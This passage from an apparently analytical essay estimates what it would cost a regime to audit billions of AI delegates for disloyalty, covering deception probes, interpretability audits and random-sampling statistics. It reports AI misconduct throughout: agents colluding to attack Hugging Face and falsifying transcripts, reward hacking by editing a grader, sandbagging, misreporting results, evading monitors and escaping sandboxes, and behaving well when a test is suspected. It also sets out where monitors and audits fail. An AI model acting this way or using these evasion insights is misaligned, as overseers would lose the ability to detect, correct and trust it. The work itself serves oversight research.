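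The probes also did well on most hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues retested seven of the types of model Cooney and colleagues had trained, and added one of their own. They asked each model about a goal it had and about goals it did not have, and checked whether the probe could tell false denials from true ones. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the model that did badly at maths on purpose. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" worked about as well as the probe.

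These results deserve some weight, but the sabotage tests are easier than the regime's problem because the experimenters had told the agents to sabotage the work. A delegate that became disloyal on its own would have no such instruction in its context.

A probe may also learn to detect something other than deception. *PRISM* (2026) points out that in several earlier tests the honest and deceptive examples came from different prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly address this by having two models deny the same goal in transcripts of the same form, when only one of them has the goal. Their probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. It can't have relied on differences in the text, but the two models' activations might also differ in other ways.

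A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents working under pressure, a simpler probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of cases at a 2 percent false-alarm rate, but only 18.9 percent at a 1 percent rate.

Changing a delegate's weights adds further computation, because its activations change too. Both Cooney and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe for each altered model. Most of the computation in training a probe goes to running the model over the training transcripts. If those averaged 2,000 tokens, and a delegate writes 50 tokens a second and reads several times faster, this would take about a twentieth of a delegate-year per version. For 1,000 versions the total is negligible. If all ten billion delegates had their own weights, it would be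 about 5 percent of the regime's computation, still far less than the deep audits that so many versions would require.

Better training data may not solve the problem of timing. The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues added to the test recommends a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, but only to enterprise customers, and denies doing so. The probe caught 94 percent of the false denials when the model's instructions described the user as an enterprise customer, but only 2 percent when they described a user on the free tier. With a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, the second result is no better than chance.

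Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in its free-tier role may not, in any useful sense, believe that it has the goal. The maths model's results suggest something similar, since AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the transcript contained an example of the behaviour the model was hiding. A delegate that would turn against the centre only in a succession crisis might closely resemble these two models.

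## What does a deep audit cost, and does the cost outgrow the delegates' ability?

Finding a disloyalty that probes miss requires a deep audit, and the example regime allows 1,000 delegate-years for it. In the earlier examples, a delegate writes 50 tokens a second and reads several times faster, so 100 tokens a second is a cautious average for inspection work. At that speed, a delegate would process about 3.2 trillion tokens in 1,000 years.

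### What auditors do

Most audits start with behaviour. An auditing agent, which is an AI model instructed to investigate another, talks to the target, puts it in staged situations and follows up anything odd. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used staged situations to study an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test of its hacking skills. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so an auditor who relied on its answers would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

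Auditors can also read the target's activations with the natural language autoencoder introduced earlier. This tool writes a description of up to about 500 tokens for one token at one layer of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that these descriptions often contain false details. When given a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the tool named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. It describes the general theme more reliably. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens, so auditors read several descriptions to learn one thing.

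The most detailed method traces which parts of the model produced a particular output. Researchers first split the activations into features, components that each tend to stand for one concept. An attribution graph then estimates how much each feature contributed to the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one on Claude Opus 4.6 after rigging a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The graph indicated that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question, then given its own result more weight than the calculator's. But a graph like this explains only one answer to one prompt, so an auditor looking for a betrayal that has not happened yet has no output to trace.

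### How often do audits find a planted goal?

To measure how well audits work, researchers plant a goal in a model and ask auditors who don't know the goal to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known target, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models (automated graders used in training). Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data.

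AI auditors did worse at first. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues found that a single agent identified the root cause in 13 percent of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42 percent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same task to a newer agent, so the results are not directly comparable. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier successes had depended on. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found a description of the activations that called the behaviour a known reward-model bias. The tool did not help agents find significantly more of the individual biases.

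Two details of that experiment matter for costs. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint turned up the idea of reward-model bias, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. An auditor who doesn't know the goal won't know which layer to read, and may have to pay to read several. Also, agents that could search only the early training text did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with more data assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly looked there.

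Models can also hide their abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game that tested ten ways to detect it. The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones.

In all these exercises, someone had planted something for the auditors to find, and the auditors knew what sort of thing to expect. The regime's auditors would usually be examining loyal versions, and a disloyal one might have a goal that nobody had thought of, so assuming a 90 percent detection rate is optimistic.

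### What the work costs today

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an investigation of the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, examined about 1,300 transcripts, and used roughly $400,000 of computing credit, or about $300 per transcript.

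Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the team had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for a higher limit, which rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. About 67,000 delegates together use that many tokens a minute. At the final limit, one of the regime's deep audits would take five and a half days of uninterrupted processing.

We can roughly convert the dollars into delegate-years. Hall and Thompson say the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, and METR's credit bought tokens at $5 per million, the team would have processed 80 billion tokens, or about 25 delegate-years, to study 2.6 billion tokens of transcripts. That is about 30 tokens of inspection for every token inspected. Both assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but even then, the regime could inspect only a small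 fraction of its delegates' work this closely.

Despite the expense, the evidence wasn't fully trustworthy. The agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, making the record show a different command from the one they ran. METR also had to leave much of the reading to what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents".

Describing activations in words costs more per token than reading transcripts. The model that writes the descriptions has the same architecture as the one it describes, so each token an auditor examines costs about as much as 500 tokens of the delegate's output. Examining every token would raise the inspection share to about 50,000 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this impractical even for a single transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

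To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, they instead examined 50 random tokens from each transcript. Writing a 500-token description for each sampled token would take a delegate about four minutes. Doing this daily for every delegate would give an inspection share of 0.3 percent, or about 29 million delegate-years annually.

But a sample of 50 tokens can miss a brief thought. If a delegate considers treason for 20 tokens in a response of 5,000, a random 50 have only an 18 percent chance of including any of them. Similarly, in a test where a model had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the text did, because the model's stated suspicion took up only a small part of a long response.

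Training the autoencoder adds little to the total. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 graphics chips. The trained autoencoder also seems to work on retrained variants of the same model, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully. If it does, a delegate with its own adapter would not need its own autoencoder.

### A hundred million components

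None of these methods gives a complete account of what a version would do. That might require explaining every component. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers extracted up to 34 million features from a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Suppose, for illustration, that one of the regime's versions has 100 million components in total. To explain one component, an inspector collects passages that activate it, guesses what it stands for and tests the guess on new text. If that takes 10,000 tokens, explaining all of them takes a trillion tokens, or about 320 delegate-years, which is within the 1,000 that the regime allows for an audit.

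A list of components might not reveal a goal. In the Haiku 3.5 experiment, agents that used features found one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the other biases. Disloyalty might also arise from components that look innocent individually. For example, if one represented the ruler's death and another the armoury's location, an auditor would be alarmed only by the connection between them.

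Suppose inspectors therefore have to examine every pair. There are 10^16 pairs if they count the effect of A on B separately from the effect of B on A. At 10,000 tokens each, examining them would take about 30 billion delegate-years for one version, or three times the regime's yearly work. Counting each pair once would halve that, but it would still be one and a half times the yearly work. Auditing all 1,000 versions in both directions would take about 3,000 years of the regime's entire computation.

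Most pairs of components presumably interact little, and calculations that need little compute could rule many of them out. If each component interacted meaningfully with only 100 others, explaining those connections would take about 32,000 delegate-years per version. For 1,000 versions, the inspection share would be 0.3 percent. So whether a complete account is feasible for the regime depends much more on how many others each component interacts with than on how many components there are. Nobody knows how extensive these interactions would be in a highly capable model, and a disloyal mechanism might involve more than two components.

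### How the bill grows with the delegates

If the regime replaces its delegates with models ten times as large, running each one takes ten times as much computation, so the total cost of audits can also rise tenfold without changing the inspection share. The share rises only if the cost of audits grows faster than the cost of running the delegates.

If the number of components grows in proportion to a delegate's size and the inspectors stay the same, the audit bill grows in the same proportion. But larger delegates may be too capable for the old inspectors to audit. If delegates become ten times as large and need inspectors ten times as large, there are ten times as many components to explain, and each token of explanation costs ten times as much. The table shows the effect on the inspection share if the number of delegates and versions stays the same.

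| What the inspectors examine | Inspectors stay the same size | Inspectors grow with the delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of text | Falls to a tenth | Unchanged |
| Every component | Unchanged | 10 times higher |
| Every pair of components | 10 times higher | 100 times higher |

Explaining every component of 1,000 versions starts at an inspection share of about 0.003 percent. Even if the inspectors grew with the delegates, both could become about 300 times as large before the share reached 1 percent. Examining 100 connections per component starts at 0.3 percent, so the share would reach 1 percent after only a threefold increase. If larger models are also more tangled, it would reach 1 percent sooner.

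Better training can also make a delegate more able without making it larger. The number of components then stays the same, but a more able delegate may be better at hiding its disloyalty, and a lower detection rate means more audits. If each audit independently finds a disloyal version with probability d, then k audits all miss it with probability (1 − d)^k. Reducing that probability to 1 percent or less takes k = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − d) audits, rounded up.

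| Detection rate of one audit | Audits per version | Inspection share for 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 0.02% |
| 50% | 7 | 0.07% |
| 13% | 34 | 0.34% |
| 1% | 459 | 4.6% |

The third row uses the success rate of Bricken and colleagues' single agent. Even with auditors that bad, deep audits would be practical as long as each one covered ten million delegates. For a one-of-a-kind delegate, the same 34 audits would take 34,000 delegate-years in total, so the regime could use them only for its most important officials.

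However, the formula overstates how much repeated audits help, because they tend to fail for the same reason. If a tenth of disloyal versions hide their disloyalty in a way that no available method reveals, repetition can never raise the detection rate above 90 percent, however much the regime spends.

False alarms accumulate too. If each audit wrongly flagged 1 percent of loyal versions, and a version had to pass 34 independent audits, 29 percent of loyal versions would fail at least one.

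### Is checking cheaper than doing?

Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, however long it took to solve. If checking loyalty is like this, a small inspector could keep up with a far more able delegate, and the inspection share could fall as delegates improve.

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, contains some striking results of this kind. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose that the prover reports the total of a polynomial formula over every setting of 30 variables, each of them 0 or 1. The total has about a billion terms, but the verifier can check it in 30 short rounds:

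1. The prover leaves one variable free and sends a short polynomial that gives the total as a function of that variable.
2. The verifier adds the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 and checks that they match the claimed total.
3. The verifier replaces the variable with a random number. The polynomial's value there becomes the new claimed total, and the next round starts with the next variable.

After the last round, the verifier itself computes one value of the original formula and compares it with the final claim. A prover that lied about the total has to send a false polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so if the verifier chooses from p numbers, the lie survives any one round with probability at most d/p. With d = 3 and p around 2 × 10^18, its chance of surviving all 30 rounds is below one in 10^16. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir extended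 this method and proved that a verifier with little time can check any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it takes astronomically long.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei applied the idea to AI in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge decides who is right. In the component example, one debater would argue that a version is loyal, and the other would look for a disloyal pair of components. If the second debater found one, the judge would need to examine only that pair, which would take 10,000 tokens instead of 30 billion delegate-years.

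This would greatly reduce the judge's computation but not necessarily the regime's. The debaters still have to find the pair, and they run on the regime's chips, so their search counts towards the inspection share. Debate lets a small trusted inspector make use of large untrusted ones. That is valuable to a regime that suspects its most able systems, but the search could still take more compute than the regime can spare. A debater running from the accused version might already be able to locate the pair, but it might also share the disloyalty and not reveal it.

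A debate about loyalty is also lopsided. A debater can prove disloyalty with one situation in which the delegate betrays the centre, which the judge can check by running the delegate, but no single demonstration can establish loyalty in every possible situation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a saboteur can use digital signatures to build a model whose behaviour differs from an honest model's only on inputs that nobody without the saboteur's key can feasibly find. No affordable amount of behavioural testing would expose such a model, although someone who studied its weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

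Even an honest debater can lose. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge where the argument fails. Later work on debate reduces this problem when people can define each step precisely. An inspector can define "these weights produced this output" that precisely, but nobody has done so for "this delegate is loyal".

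Experiments give the optimistic view some support. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that a weak monitor became better at overseeing a strong agent when the monitor had more computation. Extra computation helped more if the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. The paper also found that a small model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a large model that reasoned briefly and performed equally well, but the small model cost more to run. A regime could choose such small models as delegates, and the extra cost would be part of running them rather than part of the inspection budget.

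### Delegates that stop thinking on paper

Written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they get smarter. Better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some later training gives models more control over what they write.

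AISI reached a similar conclusion in December 2026 from its tests of new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes.

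AISI also tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 percent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. AISI had switched off Mythos 5.2's safeguards, and the 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of its runs in which it refused to try.

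As long as delegates write down their plans, an inspector can read them. If they reason silently instead, the inspector has to rely on narrow probes or pay far more to have activations put into words.

Delegates may also behave well because they suspect a test. In a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, though this doesn't show that it believed so or behaved differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic's own audit tried to measure the effect more directly. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far the model's internal suspicion of a test shaped a concrete choice. The score was high in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic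 says little about whether the suspicion made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

Suppose, pessimistically, that a disloyal delegate behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, which happens in a fraction a of tests. Only the remaining 1 − a of tests can expose it, so the regime has to run 1/(1 − a) times as many. If a is 96 percent, that means 25 times as many tests. If each audit consisted entirely of behavioural tests, the inspection share for 1,000 versions would then rise from 0.01 to 0.25 percent, which is still small. At 99.9 percent it would reach 10 percent, and if the delegate suspected every test, no amount of testing would expose it.

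Some of AISI's results favour the inspectors. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, and models still had difficulty keeping a forbidden subject out of their reasoning for tens of thousands of words. A coup that takes months of planning should therefore be easier to catch than a single guard that opens a gate on cue.

Inspectors can also try to remove the suspicion by steering the model, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations to make a belief stronger or weaker. This requires very little computation. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals partly so that they can remove suspicion. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 away from the idea of a test, they used their autoencoder to look for signs of suspicion and found fewer on all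 six evaluations they tried. However, they can't observe what the model believes, and they warn that their measure is good only for comparisons. An inspector could use it to see that a delegate had become less suspicious, but not to confirm that its suspicion had gone.

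## What can a random sample reveal?

A deep audit is cheap when it covers ten million identical delegates, but no regime could afford a separate one for every delegate that has learned something different. A regime could instead audit a small random sample and use the results to judge the rest.

For about a century, factories have tested a few random items from each batch and accepted or rejected the whole batch based on the result. The engineers Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed this method, called acceptance sampling, at Bell Labs in the late 1920s, and the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the handbook of the US standards agency NIST, explains that the army couldn't test every bullet because none would be left to ship, but if it tested none, defective bullets might fail in battle.

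A regime may be unable to tolerate a few traitors, which makes its problem much harder than that of an army that can accept a few duds per batch.

### The chance of missing every disloyal delegate

Suppose the centre inspects a random fraction f of its delegates, and an inspection exposes a disloyal one with probability d, the detection rate. To catch a particular disloyal delegate, the centre has to pick it and then see through it, which happens with probability f·d. The delegate escapes with probability 1 − f·d. If there are K disloyal delegates and each escapes or not independently of the others, the chance that the centre misses them all is

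(1 − f·d)^K

To be 99 percent sure of catching at least one, the centre has to reduce the chance of catching none to 0.01. The table gives the sample size needed for ten billion delegates. The last column gives the work required if each inspection is a deep audit of 1,000 delegate-years.

| Disloyal delegates | Sample if inspections never miss (d = 1) | Sample if they miss half the time (d = 0.5) | Inspection share for deep audits (d = 1) |
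|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 46,000 | 92,000 | 0.46% |
| 10,000 | 4.6 million | 9.2 million | 46% |
| 100 | 450 million (4.5%) | 900 million (9%) | 4,500% |
| 10 | 3.7 billion (37%) | 7.4 billion (74%) | 37,000% |
| 1 | 9.9 billion (99%) | Impossible | 99,000% |

If a million delegates were traitors, or one in 10,000, the centre could almost certainly discover that there were traitors using less than half a percent of its computation. If there were only a hundred, it would need inspections that use far less computation than a deep audit. At an inspection share of 1 percent, each of the 450 million inspections could use at most 81 delegate-days. By the earlier estimate, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about 30 tokens of inspection for every token inspected. An inspector processes tokens about twice as fast as a delegate writes them, so reading one day's work that closely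 takes about 15 delegate-days. An inspection of 81 delegate-days could therefore cover about five days of each sampled delegate's work.

The sample of 46,000 would also miss nearly all the traitors, since it would contain fewer than five of the million on average. Inspectors might find others by following leads from those few, but from the sample alone the centre would learn only that some delegates were traitors.

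The 99 percent confidence level is a matter of judgment. Guidance from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) suggests 99 percent for plants meant for planting, and 80 to 95 percent for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. With a million traitors, lowering the confidence level from 99 to 95 percent would reduce the sample from 46,000 to 30,000.

A lower detection rate is a bigger problem. Halving the rate doubles the sample needed. If inspections miss a traitor half the time and there are six traitors or fewer, the centre can't reach 99 percent confidence in a single round even by inspecting every delegate. The rate may not stay fixed either. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, by the economists Gans and Holden (2026), finds that stronger auditing makes the violations it fails to deter better hidden.

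### Why the size of the workforce hardly matters

When disloyalty is rare, a 99 percent chance of catching at least one disloyal delegate requires roughly 4.6/(p·d) random inspections, where p is the proportion of delegates that are disloyal and d is the probability that inspecting a disloyal delegate reveals its disloyalty. If one in 10,000 is disloyal and inspections always detect disloyalty, about 46,000 inspections are enough, whether the workforce is ten billion or ten trillion.

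Vets rely on the same fact when they test animals for disease. In one calculation, *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens* gives a sample of 313 animals for a population of known size and 332 for an infinite one. It recommends the larger sample when the population size is unknown.

But a plot may need only a fixed number of members, who would make up a smaller share of a larger workforce. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face incident joined the attack. A random sample of six would have had a better than 99 percent chance of including an attacker. If the same 700 had been hiding among ten billion delegates, the centre would have had to inspect about 66 million to be equally sure. If the regime then grew to 100 billion delegates, it would have to inspect about 660 million. Both samples are about 0.66 percent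 of the workforce, so growth would not reduce the share that the centre has to inspect.

### When the inspector fails on every copy

The formula also assumes that an inspector who misses one disloyal delegate might still catch the next. With copies, this is often false, for the same reason that repeated audits of one version tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where an inspection method works on every copy or on none, the chance of missing them all becomes

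(1 − d) + d·(1 − f)^K

With a detection rate of 90 percent, this can never fall below 10 percent, even if the centre inspects every delegate it has.

The auditors failed in AISI's sandbagging game (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*), which suggests that this is a real possibility. They had only five models to examine, but more models of the same kind would not have helped much.

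Resemblance causes a milder problem when inspectors take many delegates from a few versions, as they might if their tools needed tuning for each one. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes how vets correct for cows in one herd being alike. They multiply the sample size by a design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)·ρ

Here b is the number of animals sampled from each herd, and ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between herds. Stevenson gives 0 to 0.05 as typical for diseases that don't spread between animals. Suppose the centre picks 46 versions at random and inspects 1,000 delegates from each. If ρ is 0.05, its 46,000 inspections give only as much information as about 900 independent ones. If ρ is 1, meaning that delegates of the same version are all loyal or all disloyal, they give only as much as 46. The centre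 can avoid this loss by drawing its sample from the whole workforce.

### Can a plot finish first?

Delegates can turn disloyal the day after an inspection, so the centre has to keep sampling. Suppose it inspects a random 1 percent of delegates every day, with a detection rate of 0.9. A disloyal delegate then has a 0.9 percent chance of being caught on any given day, and the average wait is 1/0.009, or 111 days. One disloyal delegate in a hundred would still be undetected after 500 days.

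A plot with more members is easier to catch because each member runs the same risk of being caught every day. The table shows the chance of catching at least one member.

| Plotters | Within a day | Within a week | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 6% | 24% |
| 10 | 9% | 47% | 93% |
| 100 | 60% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

A hundred plotters who needed a week to prepare would very probably fail, but ten who needed a day would very probably succeed. Delegates that think and communicate at the speed of software may not need more than a day.

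Large plots also tend to leave more evidence. The news site Semafor reported that investigators of the Hugging Face attack found more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. A lone delegate that waits for a succession crisis may write nothing down. The detection rate of 0.9 is most doubtful for this kind of delegate, because an inspector who reads its work will find no evidence of its plan.

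Sampling does better against disloyalty that spreads. *Optimal Sampling Strategies for Detecting Zoonotic Disease Epidemics* models when regular sampling will first detect a disease as the infected population changes. The regime would face a similar problem if delegates passed a corrupting lesson to each other through a shared memory. Suppose one delegate is disloyal on the first day and the number doubles daily. By the ninth day, only 256 of ten billion delegates would be disloyal, and the centre would have a 99 percent chance of having caught at least one of them.

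Shortening the average wait takes more computation. The inspection share is the fraction of delegates sampled each day multiplied by the number of delegate-days each inspection takes. At 1 percent a day, an inspection that takes one delegate-day gives a share of 1 percent. A close reading of one day's work, at METR's rate, takes about 15 delegate-days and would raise the share to 15 percent. To cut the average wait from 111 days to 11, the centre would have to inspect ten times as many delegates each day, and the close readings alone would then use one and a half times as much computation as the delegates' work.

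### How many loyal delegates would fail?

Suppose the centre inspects 450 million delegates, the number needed to detect a plot of a hundred, and its inspections wrongly flag 5 percent of the loyal ones. It will get about 22 million false alarms, while the sample will contain four or five real plotters on average.

The proportion of alarms that are real depends on the proportion of disloyal delegates p, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate q:

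real alarms / all alarms = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·q)

*Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures* describes how vets use the same formula for foot-and-mouth disease. If a hundred of ten billion delegates were plotting, even an inspection that caught all of them would produce five million false alarms for every real one.

Governments have faced this problem when screening their own staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered whether American agencies should use lie detectors to screen employees. In one of its examples, reported by CBS News, 10 of 10,000 workers are spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of them, an estimated 1,606 innocent workers would also fail, about 200 for each spy caught. The agency would then have to either investigate everyone who failed or damage the careers of many loyal people. Screening is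 also harder than investigating a known crime, because the examiner doesn't know what to ask about.

Deep audits of all 22 million suspects would take more than twice the regime's yearly computation. The centre could first put the suspects through two more tests that take little computation. If each test also had a 5 percent false-alarm rate and its errors were independent, only about 56,000 loyal delegates would fail all three, and deep audits of those would take a manageable 0.56 percent of the yearly computation. However, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a loyal delegate whose job is to negotiate with rebels will probably fail all three tests. Each extra test also gives a real plotter another chance to pass.

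Unlike a human agency, a regime of AI delegates can also reset every suspect to a state it has already tested, without investigating further. Twenty-two million resets would affect only 0.2 percent of the workforce. Under the daily sampling schedule described above, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a loyal delegate would lose its memory about once every five and a half years, which would probably be acceptable in most clerical jobs.

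Resets would work less well for the envoy whose value lies in three years of negotiations. They would also destroy evidence about accomplices unless the centre kept a copy, and they would not remove a disloyalty already present in the approved weights.

Better inspectors could lower the false-alarm rate, but only if their training rewards them for recognising when a model has nothing wrong with it. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI auditor to investigate models that sometimes had a planted behaviour. Under their early scoring rules, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations. They also included models with nothing to find, which proved necessary to keep false alarms low. A small model trained this way, Claude Haiku 4.5,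 matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure of auditing. Cheaper inspectors would allow larger samples for the same money, but these tests used planted behaviours.

### What did AI auditors catch in METR's transcripts?

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson measured how well current models do this kind of inspection. They used records that METR had published a year earlier, so they could compare the models' verdicts with those of human reviewers.

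METR's *MALT* (2025) describes a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems, covering 21 models and 403 tasks. Reviewers checked 2,690 transcripts by hand and found misbehaviour or other notable behaviour in 1,676 of them. The two main kinds of misbehaviour were reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to build a system for solving programming problems. It found that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every answer would pass.

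METR found over a hundred cases of reward hacking in ordinary runs, but when it searched for natural sandbagging, it found nothing severe. It therefore told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back, and had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the written reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious and that agents may be able to use subtler methods.

Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with two auditors METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They had to leave out Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, which refused to label the transcripts. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 percent of the sandbagging.

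They conclude that such auditors don't look feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, because catching more cases means sorting through more false alarms. The same auditors seem extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

80 percent is probably optimistic for an audit regime. In METR's original tests, access to the agents' written reasoning was crucial for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. Cheating usually leaves a trace in the code, whereas deliberate underperformance may look like a genuine failure. If delegates stop writing down their reasoning, auditors will lose much of the evidence behind these results.

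### Counting the disloyal without catching them

Suppose an auditor with a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent reads 10,000 sessions, of which 200 involve misconduct. It will flag about 160 of those 200 and about 490 of the other 9,800. About three-quarters of its alarms will be false, so a single alarm is not enough reason to punish a delegate.

But the total is still informative. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* uses the underlying relationship for surveys of parasites. The overall alarm rate is p·d + (1 − p)·q, so the centre can work backwards to the proportion of bad sessions:

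p = (alarm rate − q) / (d − q)

Here the alarm rate is 650 in 10,000, or 6.5 percent, and the formula gives (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 2 percent. This is correct, even though the auditor doesn't know which alarms are real. With a sample of this size, chance would usually move the estimate by no more than about 0.6 percentage points either way. A sample of a million would reduce that to 0.06 points.

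Two percent is a realistic rate for some kinds of misconduct by today's agents. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, an AI research organisation. Around 2 percent of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and around 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted a test it could not convert. At a 2 percent rate, a random sample of 228 sessions would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one case.

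The method fails when the share of disloyal sessions is smaller than the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate in the example were 5.5 percent rather than 5, the same 650 alarms would imply that 1.3 percent of sessions were bad, not 2 percent. A larger sample would not correct this error, because it comes from the assumed rate. A conspiracy of a hundred among ten billion delegates would raise the alarm rate by less than a millionth of a percentage point, and nobody will ever know the false-alarm rate that precisely.

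A change in the proportion of bad sessions is easier to measure than the proportion itself. If the proportion rose from 2 to 3 percent, the alarm rate would rise from 6.5 to 7.25 percent. With 100,000 sessions sampled each week, chance alone would almost never produce such a jump. The centre could detect it without knowing the false-alarm rate, provided that rate had not changed, but it might have changed if delegates had just started a new kind of work. Random samples are therefore well suited to detecting that values are drifting across the workforce, or that a new version has a common fault.

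A clean sample is weak evidence against a small conspiracy, so the centre has to decide how small a plot it needs to find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes the same decision, based on the potential harm, when it checks whether a state has diverted nuclear material. According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the agency chooses its sample by the probability of finding at least one defective item if enough items are defective to yield a significant quantity of material, roughly the amount needed for a bomb. The centre could similarly estimate the smallest number of disloyal delegates that could do irreparable damage. If that number is a million, it can inspect 46,000 delegates and be fairly confident of finding at least one that is disloyal. If a single delegate at a weapons site could do such damage, the centre has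 to inspect every delegate at that site.

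## When does the threat of an audit keep delegates loyal?

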